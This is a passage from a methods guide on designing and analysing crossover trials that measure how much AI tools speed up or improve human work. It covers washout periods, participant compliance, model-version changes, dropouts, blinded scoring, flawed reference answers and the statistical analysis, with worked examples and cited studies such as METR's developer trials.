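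Their comparison is weak evidence in both directions. With four pathologists in each order, one group may have read faster anyway, and a longer gap between periods would not change that. Memory that helped both groups equally would not appear as a difference between the orders. Still, someone who half recognises a slide could plausibly find the important area sooner without diagnosing it any better. The analysts' employer, like any researcher whose main outcome is time, therefore has more reason to use new tasks.

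The right gap also depends on how many cases people see and how long they spend on each. In the lung trial, the median reading without AI took 95 seconds. Radiologists in Wang and colleagues' study spent much longer on each scan because they had to write a report. Without AI, chest scans took junior radiologists an average of 380 seconds and more experienced ones 539. Someone who spent nine minutes on each of 40 scans will probably remember more of them after two weeks than someone who spent a minute and a half on each of 658 scans will after four weeks.

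Radiologists may also remember the AI's findings. Wang and colleagues' system drafts a list of abnormalities for the radiologist to check, and senior radiologists scored the abdominal reports as 11.3% more complete with its help. If a radiologist remembered a small kidney cyst from the draft and included it in an unaided report two weeks later, that report would score higher and the AI's benefit would look smaller.

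Researchers who have to reuse cases can measure memory by mixing some new cases into the second period. If readers are faster or more accurate on the old cases than on new ones of similar difficulty in the same condition, they probably remember something about the old ones. Asking readers which cases they recognise is an easier check, but having seen a case before can influence them even if they don't recognise it.

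### Why a gap does not undo learning

A washout can help participants forget specific cases, but a longer one may strengthen useful techniques they learned from the tool, because they go on using them. A pathologist has no reason to think about a particular slide during the four weeks between periods, and sees many similar ones in that time. But an analyst who learned from the tool to look in the appendix first can practise this habit in ordinary work throughout the washout that was meant to remove it.

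Athabasca University's *Advantages and Disadvantages of Within-Subjects Designs* gives the example of deep breathing, which people who have learned it may use automatically, even when a researcher asks them not to. Putting them in the control condition afterwards therefore makes little sense, and the university recommends separate groups in such cases.

A washout may help people recover skill they lost while using the AI tool. An analyst who has become careless while relying on drafts could recover after a few weeks of working by hand. But if the office already has a similar AI tool, using it during the washout will add to the reliance. The researcher should therefore decide what people may use between periods as well as how long to wait.

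After a long gap, people may miss the second session, as a quarter did in the medical labelling trial. Over several months, people may also change jobs, and the tool's maker may change the model. If the trial uses new tasks, waiting for weeks has little benefit to offset these risks.

### Checking unaided work after AI use

A crossover trial gives some evidence of how AI use affects later unaided work, because half the participants work alone after using the tool. In the lung trial, four pathologists read every case with AI and then, at least four weeks later, without it. If using AI had badly damaged their unaided accuracy, the AI's apparent benefit would probably have been larger in the second period than in the first, but it was slightly smaller. However, the pathologists had at least four weeks to recover any lost skill, and they may have remembered some of the diagnoses they had made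 with the AI's help. The result is therefore reassuring about brief use but provides little evidence about years of reliance.

In the security-warning study by Johnson and colleagues, people who used the explaining tool first did much better with the conventional tool than people who used the conventional tool first. The researchers had no earlier test to check whether the groups already differed in ability.

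A short test by hand before and after period 1 would provide that check. Each of the 24 analysts could do one set of five reports in the first test and a different set in the second, with half of each group doing the sets in the opposite order. If analysts who worked by hand in period 1 become 10 minutes faster and those who used the tool become 4 minutes faster, the tool users have learned less than they would have from ordinary practice, but there is no sign that they have become worse. If the tool users become 5 minutes slower while the others improve, they may be losing skill, and the employer should run a longer trial with separate groups before introducing the tool for everyone's daily work.

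## Keeping participants to their condition and scoring their work

Participants in a crossover trial do half their work without the AI tool, which people who use AI every day are increasingly unwilling to do. Those who agree may still use AI secretly or leave the hardest reports unfinished. The researcher has to prevent this where possible, record any cases that still occur, and score both halves of the work in the same way.

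### METR's two trials

METR ran into the problem when it repeated a trial of AI tools for software developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes both trials. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The first trial, in early 2025, covered 16 developers and 246 tasks. The follow-up began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

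| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither estimate from the follow-up differs significantly from zero. METR (2026) thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but considers these data very weak evidence of how much.

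METR's main concern is that some developers and tasks never entered the trial. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led to more refusals. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them by hand. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

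Randomisation cannot correct for developers choosing which tasks to submit. If a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, the average saving is 25%. If the developer submits only the first seven, the trial will show a saving of 10%.

The size of the error in METR's trial is uncertain. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blogger's reanalysis of the data (TFD, 2026), estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers made these predictions before they knew the condition. If a third of all tasks were missing and AI would have sped those up by 12%, the overall figure would rise only from 6% to about 8%. But a few missing tasks that AI would have cut from 20 hours to 2 could change the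 result a great deal.

The follow-up also lost tasks after randomisation. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Losing such tasks can hide a large saving. For example, if eight of ten reports each take an analyst 60 minutes by hand and 50 with the tool, and the two hardest each take 180 by hand and 90 with the tool, the averages are 84 and 58 minutes, a saving of 26. If analysts give up on the two hardest reports whenever they have to do them by hand, the human-only average falls to 60 and the apparent saving to 2 minutes.

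Time has become harder to measure because AI agents carry out tasks of many steps on their own, and developers often worked on something unrelated while they waited for an agent to finish. If an analyst has agents work on three reports in overlapping periods, each report might take 50 minutes from start to finish, but all three might be ready after 70 minutes. Adding up the separate times gives 150 minutes, more than twice the time that passed.

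### What changes when the researcher assigns the tasks

In the analysts' trial, the employer chooses the reports. That removes some of METR's problems but not others:

| Problem in METR's follow-up | In a crossover with assigned tasks |
|---|---|
| People refuse to take part | Remains, though each person works without AI for less time |
| People hold back tasks that suit AI | Avoided |
| People leave human-only tasks unfinished | Remains, though a time limit reduces the error |
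| Time is hard to count when agents run in parallel | Remains, unless the researcher times the whole batch |
| The quality of the work differs between conditions | Remains, so the researcher has to score it |
| People choose different work when they have AI | Avoided, but the assigned tasks may not resemble that work |

Refusals should be fewer in a crossover because it can require only a day or two of work without AI, instead of half of someone's work over several months. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. It has also considered giving each developer only one condition, but expects this to increase refusals because some developers would have to do every task without AI.

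Assigned tasks may not match the work people would choose to do with AI. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR asked the question. One likely reason is that people use AI for jobs that were not worth doing before, such as building an interactive display of their data. If the employer uses reports from last year's files as the analysts' tasks, the trial measures the time AI saves on the kind of work they did last year.

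The survey also suggests what people would want in return for working without AI, since the median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR calls this weak evidence because the answers varied widely and an AI model had estimated the salaries. But METR also expects trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows. Surveys are cheaper but can't replace measured times, because the developers in the first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

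A newer METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), had no human-only condition. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that others reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This comparison is useful to an employer who is thinking of replacing an existing tool, but it does not show how much time either model saves over working by hand. A crossover version would need a second task of similar difficulty.

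### Defining and checking the conditions

"No AI" is too vague an instruction for the human-only condition, because search engines, translation programs and spreadsheets may contain AI features. The researcher should list the permitted tools for each condition before the trial. If everyone in an office already uses a chatbot, a trial that bans it would compare the new tool with a way of working that nobody there follows any more. An employer who wants to know what the new tool adds should allow the chatbot in both conditions and say so in the report.

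*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends checking compliance with activity logs, screen recordings or technical restrictions on access to AI, and telling participants about the logging when they consent. The logs matter most in the human-only condition, because an analyst in the AI-assisted condition who ignores the tool's drafts has usually not broken any rule. That condition is access to the tool, and some of the employer's staff will ignore it too.

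When analysts secretly use the tool on batches they should do by hand, its benefit looks smaller. If the tool saves 20 minutes a batch and they use it on a quarter of those batches, the average time in the human-only condition falls by 5 minutes and the apparent saving is 15 minutes. Secret use also makes it easier to claim that the two conditions are equivalent, because it shrinks the difference between them.

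The main analysis should still count every batch under its assigned condition, which statisticians call an intention-to-treat analysis. Moving the secretly assisted batches to the other condition, or dropping them, would leave the human-only condition with only the reports analysts were content to do by hand. As a further check, the researcher can divide the apparent saving by the difference in tool use between the conditions. Here analysts used the tool on all batches in one condition and a quarter in the other, so the apparent saving of 15 minutes becomes 15/0.75, or 20 minutes.

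But this correction works only if the tool saves as much time on the secretly assisted batches as on the rest. If it saves 35 minutes on those and 15 on the others, the average saving is still 20 minutes, but the trial shows 11.25 and the correction raises that only to 15. Preventing the problem is much better, for instance by blocking the tool during the human-only period.

### Keeping the tool the same

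The researcher should fix the model version and settings, and record both for every session. A company that hosts a model can change it without notice, and access can end for reasons outside the company's control. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026) reports that a US export-control order cut off Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, and that most developers who had been using it in Anthropic's coding tool went back to Claude Opus 4.8 until 1 July.

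If this happened between the two periods of the analysts' trial, those in sequence BA would have used the better model and those in AB the older one. If the better model saves 20 minutes, the older one saves 10, and practice saves 10 in the second period, the measured saving would be 20 minutes in AB and 10 in BA. The average would be 15 minutes, which is not the saving from either model. The researcher would also estimate the practice effect at 5 minutes instead of 10.

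If the tool only prepares drafts, the researcher can generate and store them all before the trial, as Ishikane and colleagues did with their summaries. A chatbot's replies can't be prepared this way because they depend on what each analyst types, but the researcher can run a few fixed test reports through it every day to detect changes. Running a model on the employer's own computers avoids the risk of it changing during the trial, if one is good enough. The protocol should also state what the researcher will do if the model becomes unavailable. Pausing the trial is usually better than continuing with a substitute.

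### Unfinished work and dropouts

People may be most likely to give up just after they lose the tool. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a series of randomised experiments. In the first, 354 people worked on fractions, some of them with an AI assistant in a sidebar. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more. Those who had used the AI skipped 20% of these problems, compared with 11% for those who had never had it, and solved 57%, compared with 73%.

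Some of that gap may have come from differences in ability or from the sidebar itself. In a second experiment with 667 people, Liu and colleagues excluded some participants based on an earlier test and gave the control group a matching sidebar. The gap in solved problems shrank to 6 percentage points (71% compared with 77%) but remained significant.

Analysts in sequence BA are in much the same position when they start their second batch, although they know that the tool will be gone. The researcher should therefore record unfinished reports by sequence as well as by condition. A time limit also helps, because the researcher can then count an unfinished report as having taken the full time and mark its missing figures wrong. In the earlier example, where analysts gave up on the two hardest reports, a limit of 120 minutes would raise the apparent saving from 2 minutes to 14. The true saving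 is 26 minutes, so the limit halves the error.

Dropouts need the same treatment. Refusals before randomisation change whom the result describes, while dropouts afterwards can also distort the comparison between sequences. Suppose the tool saves 30 minutes for half the analysts in each sequence and 10 minutes for the others. If three of the six analysts in sequence BA who save 30 minutes refuse to go back to working by hand, the average saving among those who remain in that sequence falls from 20 minutes to 16.7. With both sequences weighted equally, the trial's estimate is then 18.3 minutes.

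In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, 34 people began without AI and 34 began with it. Seven of the first group and ten of the second missed the second session. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and the researchers recorded illness or scheduling conflicts as the reasons. But they could not properly check whether the people who left differed from those who stayed, because participants took the personality and reasoning tests during their session without AI. The ten who left after starting with AI never took them. The researcher in the analysts' trial should collect such information, including a timed report written without AI, before randomising anyone.

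### Scoring the work

Assessors should not know which condition the work came from. An assessor who distrusts AI may search harder for mistakes in the AI-assisted forms, and one who favours it may overlook them. In the analysts' trial, someone who is not scoring can copy the figures from all 48 batches into the same plain layout, remove names, dates and file histories, and shuffle the batches before scoring.

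Written text is harder to disguise because its headings and stock phrases can reveal that AI was used, and removing them also changes the work the assessor is supposed to judge. One solution is to score the text against a list of points it should contain and leave style out of the main outcome.

The researcher can check the blinding by asking the assessor to guess the condition of each batch. An assessor guessing at random would get 31 or more of the 48 right only about 3% of the time. A score that high may mean that traces of AI remain, but an assessor who correctly believes that AI improves the work will also guess many conditions correctly from quality alone.

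Every assessor should score work from both conditions by the same written rules. If a strict assessor marked the human-only batches and a lenient one marked the AI-assisted batches, the tool would appear to improve accuracy. At least two people should score some of the same batches independently, so the researcher can measure how closely they agree. Scoring by software avoids these difficulties where the work allows it. Shihab and colleagues used automatic tests to check whether each student's program displayed the new feature, responded correctly and saved the data.

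They also measured time, which is essential because people can finish sooner by checking less. Conversely, an analyst may save 20 minutes with the tool and spend that time looking for errors, so the batch takes as long as before but contains fewer mistakes. Some developers in METR's follow-up said that the quality of their code, or how much documentation and testing they added, differed between the conditions, which task times alone do not show. METR's later pilot dealt with this by comparing how long participants took to reach the same result.

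The task must also be hard enough to leave room for higher scores. If analysts already get 99% of the figures right by hand, the tool can improve accuracy by at most one percentage point. A small pilot will show whether most people score close to full marks. If they do, the researcher can choose longer reports or ask for figures that take some calculation.

### When the reference answers are wrong

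Even a blinded assessor needs correct answers to mark against. Errors in this reference standard can make a tool look worse or better than it is, depending on whether the tool makes the same errors.

In a hypothetical trial with 100 yes-or-no cases, the reference standard has the wrong answer for 10. People are actually right on 80% of the cases alone and 90% with AI. If their mistakes are unrelated to those in the reference standard, their measured accuracy is 74% alone and 82% with AI, so the measured gain is 8 points instead of 10. But if the AI learned from the same faulty labels and gives the same 10 wrong answers, people who follow it on every case will score 100%, although only 90% of their answers are correct. The measured gain is then 26 points.

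*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* examines the problem with real data by scoring the same decisions twice. Fifty-one Hungarian secondary-school students without medical training completed both sessions, in which they judged whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed arthritis, once with AI and once without. The AI was right on 35 of the 50, according to the labels in the public repository that supplied the X-rays. The researchers had picked images that gave it this mix of right and wrong answers to see when students would follow it.

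The repository's labels were the first reference standard. For the second, a radiologist and two trainees graded the X-rays from 0 (no arthritis) to 4 without seeing the labels, the AI's answers or the students' answers. They then met to settle their disagreements. They graded 23 of the 50 images 1, meaning it was unclear whether the patient had arthritis, and the researchers left these out of the main analysis. In the results below, an odds ratio above 1 favours AI.

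| Reference standard | Images | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 1.23 (1.08 to 1.40) | 0.002 |
| Radiologist panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 1.16 (0.93 to 1.45) | 0.178 |

AI clearly helped the students when their answers were scored against the repository labels. They may have gained nothing when scored against the panel, but the interval for that result is wide enough to include the full gain found with the repository labels. A second analysis, which compared each student's overall scores, found a significant gain against the panel (P = 0.037), so a small benefit on the clear images is quite possible.

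Most of the drop came from leaving out the unclear images. On the 27 clear ones, the gain was not significant even when scored against the repository labels (odds ratio 1.14). On the 23 unclear ones, scored the same way, the odds ratio was 1.37. By those labels, students changed 116 decisions on the unclear images from wrong to right after seeing the AI's answer, and 26 from right to wrong. But the panel could not determine the right answers for these images, and the repository also supplied the labels used to train the AI, so agreement with the repository is poor evidence of a better diagnosis.

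The result also depended on how the unclear images were labelled. When the researchers kept all 50 images and counted the unclear ones as healthy, the gain almost disappeared, with an odds ratio of 1.02. When they counted them as arthritis, the odds ratio was 1.11, still not significant.

The panel's grades are not necessarily closer to the truth than the repository's. Before they met, the panel's members agreed only slightly better than chance on the five grades (kappa 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also gave higher grades on average than the repository, so they may have been readier to diagnose arthritis. The study therefore shows that the estimated benefit depends on the reference standard, but it does not show which estimate is right.

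Raw accuracy on the 27 clear images is also hard to interpret, because 21 of them showed arthritis. A student who answered "arthritis" every time would have scored 77.8%, about what students scored without AI. Averaging the accuracy for knees with arthritis and the accuracy for healthy knees avoids this problem, and that average rose from 76.4% to 81.0% with AI. But only six knees were healthy, so a few images could account for much of the increase.

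The two conditions also differed in more than the use of AI. In the human-only condition, students gave one diagnosis and said how confident they were. In the AI-assisted condition, they first marked visible signs of arthritis on a checklist and made an unaided diagnosis. They then saw the AI's answer and decided whether to change their own. The checklist or the chance to reconsider could have improved their diagnoses even without AI.

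The researchers could test the first explanation because they had recorded the unaided diagnoses. These matched the repository labels 60.4% of the time, the same rate as in the human-only condition, so the checklist probably made little difference. They could not test the second explanation because students always had the AI's answer in front of them when they reconsidered. A fairer human-only condition would have included the same checklist and a second look at each X-ray.

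A good reference standard is easier to make for the analysts' reports, because most figures have one right answer. Two experienced people outside the trial can extract the figures independently, with a third to settle disagreements. They should work from the original reports rather than correct the tool's drafts, because they might overlook some of the tool's mistakes. If a report gives a cost both with and without tax, they should decide before the trial whether to accept either figure or leave the item out. In the X-ray study, the researchers set up the panel only after a preliminary analysis made them doubt the repository's labels.

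## Estimating the effect of AI assistance and the period effect

After timing and scoring the work, the researcher has two results for each analyst, one for work done by hand and one for work done with the tool. The researcher can then separate the tool's effect from the effect of practice with a few subtractions.

### Two effects from four averages

The usual model treats each time as the sum of an overall average, a personal level, a period effect, a condition effect and random error. *Assessing individual equivalence in parallel group and crossover designs* uses the same model to compare two versions of a drug. For the analysts, it looks like this:

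time = μ + s − π (second period only) − θ (with the tool only) + e

Here μ is the average time for a first batch by hand, and s is how many minutes slower than average a particular analyst is. People gain π minutes in the second period, for example from practice, and the tool saves θ minutes. The error e is whatever else makes one batch faster or slower, such as a phone call. On average, the model predicts these times:

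| Sequence | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 1 minus period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | μ | μ − π − θ | π + θ |
| BA | μ − θ | μ − π | π − θ |

The researcher first subtracts each analyst's second time from the first, which removes the personal level s. The average difference is π + θ in sequence AB and π − θ in sequence BA. Subtracting the second of these from the first leaves 2θ, and adding them leaves 2π. Therefore

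saving from the tool = (AB difference − BA difference) ÷ 2

gain in the second period = (AB difference + BA difference) ÷ 2

Suppose the 24 analysts produce these average times, in minutes per batch:

| Sequence | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 1 minus period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB (12 analysts) | 60 by hand | 42 with the tool | 18 |
| BA (12 analysts) | 50 with the tool | 52 by hand | −2 |

The tool saves (18 + 2)/2 = 10 minutes, and the second period is (18 − 2)/2 = 8 minutes faster.

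The uncertainty depends on how much the differences vary between analysts in the same sequence. If their standard deviation is 12 minutes in both sequences, the formula that Sparrow, DeMolles and colleagues (2023), in *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease*, give for the standard crossover t-test becomes

standard error = ½ × 12 × √(1/12 + 1/12) = 2.45 minutes

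With 24 analysts and two averages to estimate, there are 22 degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval extends 2.07 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The estimated saving is 10 minutes, with an interval from 4.9 to 15.1. The gain in the second period has the same standard error, so its interval runs from 2.9 to 13.1.

Any statistics program can do this calculation. The researcher enters each analyst's period 1 time minus period 2 time and compares the two sequences with an ordinary two-sample t-test. The program will report a difference of 20 minutes and an interval from 9.8 to 30.2, and the researcher has to halve all three numbers. Forgetting to halve them doubles the tool's apparent benefit, and the mistake is hard to notice in the output because the P value is the same either way.

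### How the same data can give the wrong answer

Each of the following analyses uses the same true effects, a saving of 10 minutes from the tool and 8 from practice:

| Trial and analysis | Estimated saving | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 AB and 12 BA, allowing for period | 10 | 4.9 to 15.1 |
| All 24 in sequence AB | 18 | 12.9 to 23.1 |
| 16 AB and 8 BA, plain average of personal savings | 12.7 | 6.7 to 18.6 |
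| 16 AB and 8 BA, allowing for period | 10 | 4.6 to 15.4 |
| 12 AB and 12 BA, plain average of personal savings | 10 | 4.0 to 16.0 |

If everyone works by hand first, the tool's estimated saving also includes the gain from practice, and here the interval excludes the true saving.

Unequal groups, whether from coin tosses or dropouts, cause a smaller version of the same error. Suppose the researcher recruits 32 analysts, 16 for each sequence, and eight in sequence BA never do their second batch. A plain average of the remaining analysts' individual time savings then includes a third of the practice effect, or 2.7 minutes. Giving the two sequences equal weight removes this error, and the interval is only slightly wider than it would be with 12 analysts in each sequence.

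With equal groups, the practice effect cancels out of the average time saved, but ignoring it still makes the estimate less precise. Analysts save an average of 18 minutes in one sequence and 2 in the other, and a paired t-test treats this gap as random variation between people. This widens the confidence interval by about a fifth, as if the trial had lost seven of its 24 analysts. *Revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2.0)* (Higgins, 2016) therefore recommends a model with terms for participant, treatment and period over a paired t-test.

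Ignoring the period effect does little harm when the effect is small compared with the variation between people. Bland analyses a trial in which 86 volunteers took a test of mental fatigue after a homeopathic preparation and after a placebo. Scores rose by about 1.9 points in the second session, while the differences between a person's two scores had a standard deviation of about 9. The estimated treatment effect was 1.0 point (95% interval −1.0 to 3.0) from a paired t-test and 1.1 (−0.9 to 3.0) after allowing for period. Bland still recommends allowing for period every time, because its effect may be larger in the next trial and the adjustment has almost no downside.

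### Why a significant period effect is no reason to discard period 2

In the analysts' trial, people worked faster in the second period, and this period effect was statistically significant (P = 0.004). The estimate of 10 minutes already adjusts for it. Some researchers nevertheless treat a significant period effect as a fault and analyse only the first period.

Anlacan, Jamora and colleagues (2026), in *A nutritional blend of taurine, vitamins B6, B9, and B12*, ran a crossover trial with 44 healthy adults. Participants took the supplement and a placebo for four weeks each, with a four-week gap between them. In the main test, they squeezed a hand grip to win small sums of money. They did better at the start of the second period than at the start of the first, which the researchers attributed to learning. Because the period effect was significant (P < 0.001), the main analysis used only the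 first period, as the researchers had planned. In that analysis, the supplement improved performance by 12% after 14 days (95% interval 1% to 23%, P = 0.039).

The paper also reports the originally planned model, which included both periods and a period term. The combined effect was not significant, which the paper attributes to the difference in starting performance. However, a period term only adjusts for improvement that is the same for everyone, and many participants had reached a ceiling. After 28 days of the first period, the median participant in both groups succeeded at every attempt, so the supplement could not raise the median. Discarding the second period did not solve this problem because it had already appeared in the first, and a harder task would have been a better solution.

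Because Anlacan and colleagues fixed their rule in advance, they could not choose whichever analysis looked better. The evidence for the supplement is still weak, because they tested several outcomes at several times without correcting for the number of tests.

Following the rule in the analysts' trial makes the estimate less precise. The difference in period 1 alone is still 60 − 50 = 10 minutes, but it now compares different people. The interval runs from −0.2 to 20.2 minutes if the correlation between a person's two times is 0.5, and from about −6 to 26 minutes if it is 0.8. A clear saving becomes an inconclusive result only because the analysts got better at their work, as people usually do. Higgins notes that analysing only the first period discards more than half of the information in a crossover trial, and often much more.

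### Many tasks per person

If the researcher times every report separately, rather than using one time per analyst per period as above, the usual choice is a mixed model. This is a regression with fixed effects for condition and period, which the researcher wants to estimate, and random effects for people and tasks, which the model treats as samples from larger groups.

When each person has one recorded time per period and nobody is missing, a mixed model adds little to the t-test. According to *Crossover trials*, it gives the same treatment effect, interval and P value, and also estimates the period effect and the variation between and within people. Sparrow and colleagues simulated 4,000 trials with 32 people each and no carryover. Both methods recovered the true effect on average, and one detected it in 84% of the trials and the other in 85%.

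With many reports, people and tasks are "crossed": each analyst does many reports, and several analysts do each report. Analysts differ in their usual speed and in how much time the tool saves them. Reports likewise differ in difficulty and in how much the tool helps. In the notation of lme4, a widely used package for the statistics program R, a model that allows for all of this is

`time ~ condition + period + (1 + condition | person) + (1 + condition | task)`

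The word "condition" inside the brackets is easy to leave out. Without it, the model allows analysts to differ in speed but treats the time saved by the tool as the same for all of them. If the tool helps some analysts much more than others, the interval for the average saving is then too narrow.

This matters most in trials with few people and many cases, such as the lung pathology trial with eight pathologists and 658 cases. The standard error of an average saving has three sources:

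standard error² = (variance between people)/N + (variance between tasks)/K + (remaining variance)/(N × K)

where N is the number of people, K is the number of tasks, and the variances are those of the savings. As an invented example, suppose the saving in reading time has a standard deviation of 15 seconds between readers and 20 seconds between cases, with another 60 seconds of random variation. The standard error is then:

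| Readers | Cases | Paired comparisons | Standard error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 658 | 5,264 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 1,316 | 10,528 | 5.4 |
| 16 | 329 | 5,264 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 658 | 10,528 | 3.9 |

Treating the 5,264 comparisons as independent would give a standard error of 0.9 seconds, which is six times too small. The comparisons contain about as much information about readers in general as 144 independent ones. Doubling the number of readers would reduce the correct standard error, even if each read half as many cases, whereas doubling the number of cases would barely change it. For a claim about only these eight readers, variation between readers doesn't add to the uncertainty, and the standard error is about 1.1 seconds.

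The confidence interval also needs a larger multiplier on the standard error when there are few people. With eight readers, the multiplier is about 2.4 instead of the usual 1.96. Some programs use 1.96 by default, so researchers should request a small-sample correction such as the Kenward-Roger method, which Anlacan and colleagues used.

A simpler analysis is often good enough. The researcher averages each analyst's times within each period and applies the t-test to the 24 differences between periods, one per analyst. The sample size is then the number of analysts, not the number of reports. This analysis doesn't account for how the results might depend on which reports were chosen, so it works best when the trial uses many different ones.

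Reports that someone completes in the same period also tend to take similar amounts of time, because a bad night's sleep, for example, can slow all of them. In *CrossCarry*, Cruz, Melo and Martinez (2023) present software that models this correlation. In one of their examples, 12 people each have ten blood pressure readings in each of three periods, and the software lets readings from the same period correlate differently from readings in different periods. They prefer generalised estimating equations to mixed models because the results depend less on assumptions about how people vary. But their method groups results only by person, so it does not account for variation between tasks.

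In an AB/BA trial, the researcher cannot distinguish an analyst's bad day from a poor response to the tool, because each analyst works in each condition during only one period. The model treats both as differences in how much people benefit. The interval for the average saving is still valid, but the researcher cannot conclude that the tool suits some analysts better than others. Testing that would require each analyst to work in each condition more than once, as in the sequences ABBA and BAAB.

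### Minutes or percentages

Task times are usually skewed, with many short tasks and a few very long ones. A tool may also save a fairly constant share of the time rather than a constant number of minutes. For example, it might cut a 20-minute report to 15 minutes and a 100-minute report to 75, saving 25% on both. Researchers therefore often analyse the logarithm of time. A difference in logarithms corresponds to a ratio, so an estimate of −0.288 means tasks take e^(−0.288) = 0.75 times as long with the tool, or 25% less time. Converting both ends of the interval in the same way gives a range of percentages.

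An analysis on the logarithmic scale can show a percentage saving even when total time rises. Suppose a tool cuts a 10-minute report to 5 minutes but lengthens a 100-minute report to 120. The average ratio on the logarithmic scale is √(0.5 × 1.2) = 0.77, a saving of 23%, but the two reports together take 125 minutes instead of 110. An employer who pays by the hour needs to know the change in total time, so the researcher should choose the main measure before the trial and report the average minutes as well.

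Logarithms don't help with every awkwardly distributed outcome. In the mental fatigue trial, many volunteers reached the maximum score of 108, and Bland doubted that any transformation would help. As a check, Bland compared the sequences with a rank test, which uses only the rank order of the differences. It gave a P value of 0.275, almost the same as the t-test's 0.277.

### Missing second periods

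Two of the 86 volunteers in that trial did not return for the second session, so the t-test used 84 people. Bland also fitted a regression with a separate term for every person. It included all 170 scores but gave the same P value as the t-test, because the single scores from the two people who did not return affected only the estimates of their own levels.

A mixed model can use scores from people who completed only one batch, because it treats each person's usual level as a draw from a common distribution. If eight analysts in sequence BA do only their first batch, their times still show how long a first batch takes with the tool. The model gives a fair estimate as long as dropping out depends only on what the researcher recorded, such as a slow first batch. But if analysts give up because the second batch is going badly, the recorded times don't reflect this, and the estimate may be biased.

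The researcher can then test how much the missing results might matter. In the trial with 16 analysts in sequence AB and eight completers in BA, the completers in BA were 2 minutes faster with the tool. If the tool would have saved the eight missing analysts 20 minutes more than it saved these completers, the average saving for BA rises to 12 minutes and the overall estimate rises from 10 minutes to 15. If it would have saved them 20 minutes less, the overall estimate falls to 5. The tool saves time in both cases, although 5 minutes may be too little to justify its cost.

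### When the model is wrong

A mixed model can produce too many false positives if it makes the wrong assumptions about how each person's results are correlated. In some of the simulations by Sparrow and colleagues, each person had one result from before the trial and one from each period. The correlation between the pre-trial and period 1 results was 0.8, while the other correlations were 0.1 and 0.2. A mixed model that assumed these correlations were equal found an effect in 8.1% of trials in which the treatment did nothing, instead of the intended 5%. The rate was 5.2% for the t-test and 5.0% for a mixed model that let the correlations differ.

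Jiang and Ding avoid such assumptions by relying on the random assignment. They treat each analyst's time under every possible sequence of conditions as fixed, and only the assigned sequence as random. If there is no carryover, the difference between the sequences in each period is an unbiased estimate of the tool's effect, whatever the distribution of the times. For the 24 analysts, the two estimates are 60 − 50 = 10 minutes and 52 − 42 = 10 minutes.

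Weighting the two periods unequally can give a more precise estimate than averaging them equally. Suppose times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes in period 1, when some analysts are still getting used to the work, and 10 minutes in period 2, with a correlation of 0.5. Jiang and Ding's formula then gives period 1 a weight of 0.29 and period 2 a weight of 0.71, which reduces the standard error from 3.5 minutes with equal weights to 2.7. The formula assumes that the tool saves the same amount of time in both periods. If it saves 4 minutes in period 1 and 16 in period 2, the weighted estimate is 12.6 minutes, while the equal average is 10.

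For trials with more periods or sequences, researchers do the same thing with a regression. They give every combination of sequence and period its own average, then add each assumption as a restriction, such as "the effect is the same in every period". The program finds the averages that best fit the data under those restrictions. It calculates standard errors from how far each person's results lie from the fitted values, instead of assuming that everyone varies equally. In large samples, these standard errors are accurate or somewhat too big, even if the regression describes the data badly.

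Jiang and Ding apply the method to a three-period trial of a painkiller for menstrual pain, where the outcome was whether the patient got relief. When they let the effect differ between periods, they estimated that the drug raised the share of patients with relief by 55, 51 and 58 percentage points. When they assumed the same effect in every period, the estimate was 55 points, and the interval (42 to 67) was about a third narrower than the intervals for single periods. Researchers can analyse the share of correct answers in an AI trial in the same way.

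In Jiang and Ding's simulations, intervals could be slightly too narrow in small samples when the researcher estimated the weights from the data, and less so without weights. The equal average is therefore safer for the analysts' trial, which has only 24 people. The method also protects only against wrong assumptions about how results vary, so the estimate is still biased if the researcher wrongly assumes that there is no carryover.

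In a very small trial, a test based on the random assignment alone cannot give a very low P value. With eight readers, four in each order, there are only 70 possible assignments, so the two-sided P value cannot be below 2/70, or about 0.029, however many cases each person reads.

### How researchers have analysed crossover experiments

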